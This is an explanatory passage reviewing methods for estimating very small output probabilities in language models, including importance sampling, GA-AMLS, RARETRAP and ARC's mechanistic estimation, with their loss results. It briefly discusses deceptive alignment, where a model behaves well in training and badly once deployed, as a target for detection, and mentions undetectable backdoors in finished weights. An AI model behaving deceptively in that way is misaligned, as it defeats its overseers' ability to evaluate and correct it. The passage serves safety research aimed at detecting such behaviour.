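Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values of p, then picked up to 256 target tokens with p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 65,536 runs per token, so plain sampling would average less than one hit per token.

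They scored each estimate p̂ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and the importance samplers often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each p̂ with a p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. The table gives averages over the eight distributions, measured on tokens left out of the fit.

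| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Importance sampling performed best, but even the best result on the four-layer model is modest. Its loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, even after a correction that used the true values.

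MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models got larger. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The clearest case is a distribution of prompts that contain phrases such as "A for American R for Return" and end with a random letter and the word "for". A model can answer by looking up what followed that letter earlier, which involves two positions at once. Between the one-layer and four-layer models, ITGIS's loss on these prompts rose from 0.80 to 2.30, while MHIS's fell from 1.23 to 0.55. On random Spanish text, however, ITGIS was better at every model size.

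QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all the target tokens, while the importance samplers need new runs for each one, an advantage the ranking doesn't reflect. ARC acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, and says it didn't build them because it is more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Training against the estimate

That interest comes from a proposal to train models against such estimates. If an estimate of p is a differentiable function of the model's weights, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling, the estimate is a weighted sum over violating inputs that the sampler found, so lowering it means correcting the model on those inputs, which is essentially adversarial training. Wu and Hilton therefore describe minimising a probability estimate as a generalisation of that method. With activation extrapolation, the same procedure could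 reduce a behaviour that no search has triggered.

Training a model against QLD could also make QLD underestimate p. QLD treats a and b separately, so the training wouldn't penalize the model for making their large values occur together. Wu and Hilton didn't try such training.

They also hope to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it recognises that it is in use. They would choose a π₀ wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. This would require estimating far smaller probabilities than anyone has tested. If each of 34 tokens is uniform over the vocabulary, a single triggering sequence has probability 10⁻¹⁵⁹.

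The tested outputs are also easy to prevent, since a filter can block a single token. The harmful behaviours that concern Wu and Hilton involve long answers or series of actions. They point out that p could still be well defined for these, for instance by using a second model to check the first one's code for bugs.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies the same models, distributions and range of p. Its method, GA-AMLS, applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations, which, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts.

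1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from π₀, record the 512 activation values just before the final normalisation and output step, and whiten them.
2. Model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal one.
3. Start with 2,000 particles taken from the recorded activations. To score a particle, compute the logits from it and take the margin of the target token.
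4. Run AMLS on these particles, keeping the top 40% at each level and using 900 Langevin steps per particle as the Markov moves.

The Langevin steps use the gradient of the fitted distribution, which pulls particles towards typical activations, and only the rising levels move them towards the target. If 40% of particles survive each level, reaching p = 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million score calculations, each running only the last step of the model.

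For the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per estimate, equivalent to some 7.6 million full runs, which is still a lot for a model this small. Plain sampling with that many runs would produce an output with p = 10⁻⁵ about 76 times, and the same runs could be used to estimate the probability of every target token. Estimating 256 tokens with GA-AMLS takes nearly half as much arithmetic as the 4.3 billion runs that produced the reference values. GA-AMLS would compare more favourably on a large model, where the last step is a small part of each run.

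### A loss that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu object to the earlier scoring because the correction a p̂ᶜ + b requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It also conceals how often a method returns zero. They score the raw estimates with a new loss:

p^(α − 2) × ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate m times too high has the same loss as one m times too low, about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), apart from the small effect of ε.

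| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |

The importance samplers drop from first place to last, mainly because some of their estimates are zero. How far they drop depends on ε. With the ε used at α = 1.5, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 30 when p is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when p is 10⁻⁵. A larger ε would reduce both penalties. QLD improved partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in its public code.

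GA-AMLS has the lowest loss at α = 1.5, except on the two-layer model, where it ties with QLD. QLD has the lowest loss at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimates are safer than underestimates when deciding whether p is below a critical probability p_c, but neither method guarantees that its errors will be overestimates.

All the tested probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of 10⁻⁷ for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, its loss would be at most 16.2 per token, less than any average in the table. This estimate requires knowing the range in advance and doesn't distinguish between tokens, but the comparison shows that GA-AMLS makes some very large errors, which dominate its average.

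The reference values are also somewhat noisy. An output with p = 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. The advantage of GA-AMLS was greatest among the rarest remaining tokens.

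### Do the modelled activations match real ones?

GA-AMLS estimates the probability of the target under the fitted distribution of activations. This equals p only if real inputs produce the same distribution, including in its far tails, and several of Parulekar and Liu's tests suggest that they often don't.

Five repeated estimates for each of 264 tokens typically agreed to within about 25%, but the average error varied between tokens by factors ranging from five to more than a thousand. The Markov moves also seemed to work well, since the scores within a level became nearly independent after a few dozen of the 900 steps. The errors therefore probably come from the fitted distribution, which running the algorithm longer wouldn't correct.

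Parulekar and Liu then varied the tails of the distribution and counted how often the estimate was at least a thousand times too low. Of 12 tokens from the hexadecimal strings, none had an estimate that low with three degrees of freedom, one did with five, six with ten and eleven with a normal distribution. The choice of distribution made little difference on Python code and English words. They attribute the hexadecimal results to the heavier tails. But if the scale of each coordinate stays at 1, as their formula indicates, fewer degrees of freedom also make the whole distribution wider. The variance is 3 with three degrees of freedom, 1.67 with five, 1.25 with ten and 1 for the normal, whereas whitened activations have variance 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra width. A test that held the variance fixed would separate the two effects.

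The assumption that coordinates are independent also matters. With five degrees of freedom, one bad underestimate remained, and it disappeared when all coordinates shared one heavy tail, so that extreme values tended to occur together. One token out of 12 is weak evidence, but the improvement is plausible because an unusual input probably disturbs many coordinates at once.

Even a distribution that fits well would include activations that no input produces. There are finitely many sequences of a given length, and their activations are isolated points in a 512-dimensional space. A particle that reaches the target region is usually not one of those points, so GA-AMLS can return a positive estimate for an output that never occurs. Unlike splitting on inputs, GA-AMLS therefore does not provide a counterexample, and Parulekar and Liu recommend combining its estimates with tests on actual inputs.

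### Splitting over whole prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, another way to make small moves possible. The method draws 200 standard normal numbers, and a fixed linear map turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small helper model. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt, which is therefore 40 tokens long. Subset simulation can then change the 200 numbers gradually, as it would for a building or an image. The method needs only the tested model's answers to the prompts, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

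The score measures the whole answer. In one set of experiments, the event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computation, and in another it is an answer that consists almost entirely of repetition. With prompts from one helper model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 1 across ten open models. Two commercial models gave these results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Length of answer | Estimated p | Runs |
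|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | very high | 20,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 20,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 6,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |

The open models always output their most likely token, but the commercial models used their providers' default random sampling, so the estimates for the commercial models reflect randomness in both the prompt and the answer.

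These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a random map, and hardly any user would type one. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. For some models, using a different helper model changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a controlled comparison between models and state that they are not rates to expect in deployment.

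In four cases with plain-sampling estimates for comparison, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities, where two features could make its estimates less accurate. Each survivor makes only nine moves per level, compared with hundreds in the image experiments, so copies may stay close together. Rounding to the nearest token can also turn different sets of 200 numbers into the same prompt, which creates ties that the method doesn't correct for.

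*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reports small probabilities for a language model, but it calculates them by multiplying an attack's success rate by an assumed share of hostile users. Its error bound limits overestimation but not underestimation.

### Estimating from a network's structure

ARC's longer-term aim is to estimate probabilities by working out what a network's weights imply. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold together. Each holds on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, then

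p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the catastrophe once. According to ARC, estimating the three factors separately would take about 3 million runs. That is enough to see each condition about once. Because one run can test all three conditions, estimating p to within 10% would take about 300 million runs.

The estimate of p depends on the three conditions being independent. If the other two hold in one out of a thousand cases where the first holds, p is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than under independence. Even then, 300 million runs would probably not contain an example. Observing outputs therefore can't justify assuming independence at this scale, and the justification has to come from the network's internal workings.

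ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such reasoning is always possible. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation that the estimator can use. In the time needed for n runs of the network, the estimator then achieves a squared error no larger than the average squared error of n random draws. Because the explanation could simply state the answer to a single question, ARC requires the estimator to answer a family of related questions and measures its average accuracy over a random choice among them.

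The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC describes informally as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampling estimate would be 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation gives a reason to expect the same output on the other inputs.

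Matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. With p = 10⁻⁹, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is lower than plain sampling's expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n for n up to about a billion. So the principle could hold without giving a useful estimate of a small p. ARC also relies on the hope that a mechanistic method matching sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

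The results so far concern random networks. In 2025, ARC had a proof sketch and experiments for fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. ARC later described an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network with less computation than sampling, on average over the weights. Parulekar and Liu cite related work on wide random networks by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026), whose method can also beat sampling on some low-probability events.

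The algorithm uses cumulants, which are statistics that include means, variances, covariances and measures of how three or more variables vary together. It starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and estimates those of each layer in turn, up to the output. More computing time lets it track higher-order cumulants. For a network 512 units wide and a budget equal to a million runs, it would track only means, variances and covariances, because the third-order cumulants have 512³ entries, or about 134 million.

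Leaving out the higher orders works for typical random weights, but training can produce weights for which those orders matter most. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. ARC later wrote that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. Real inputs are also a problem, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of the prompts that people type.

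Structure may also be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC therefore proposes to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms, and hopes this would take about as much computation as training. A client who receives only the finished network, as in the backdoor scenario of Goldwasser and colleagues, could not use this method because they cannot observe the training.
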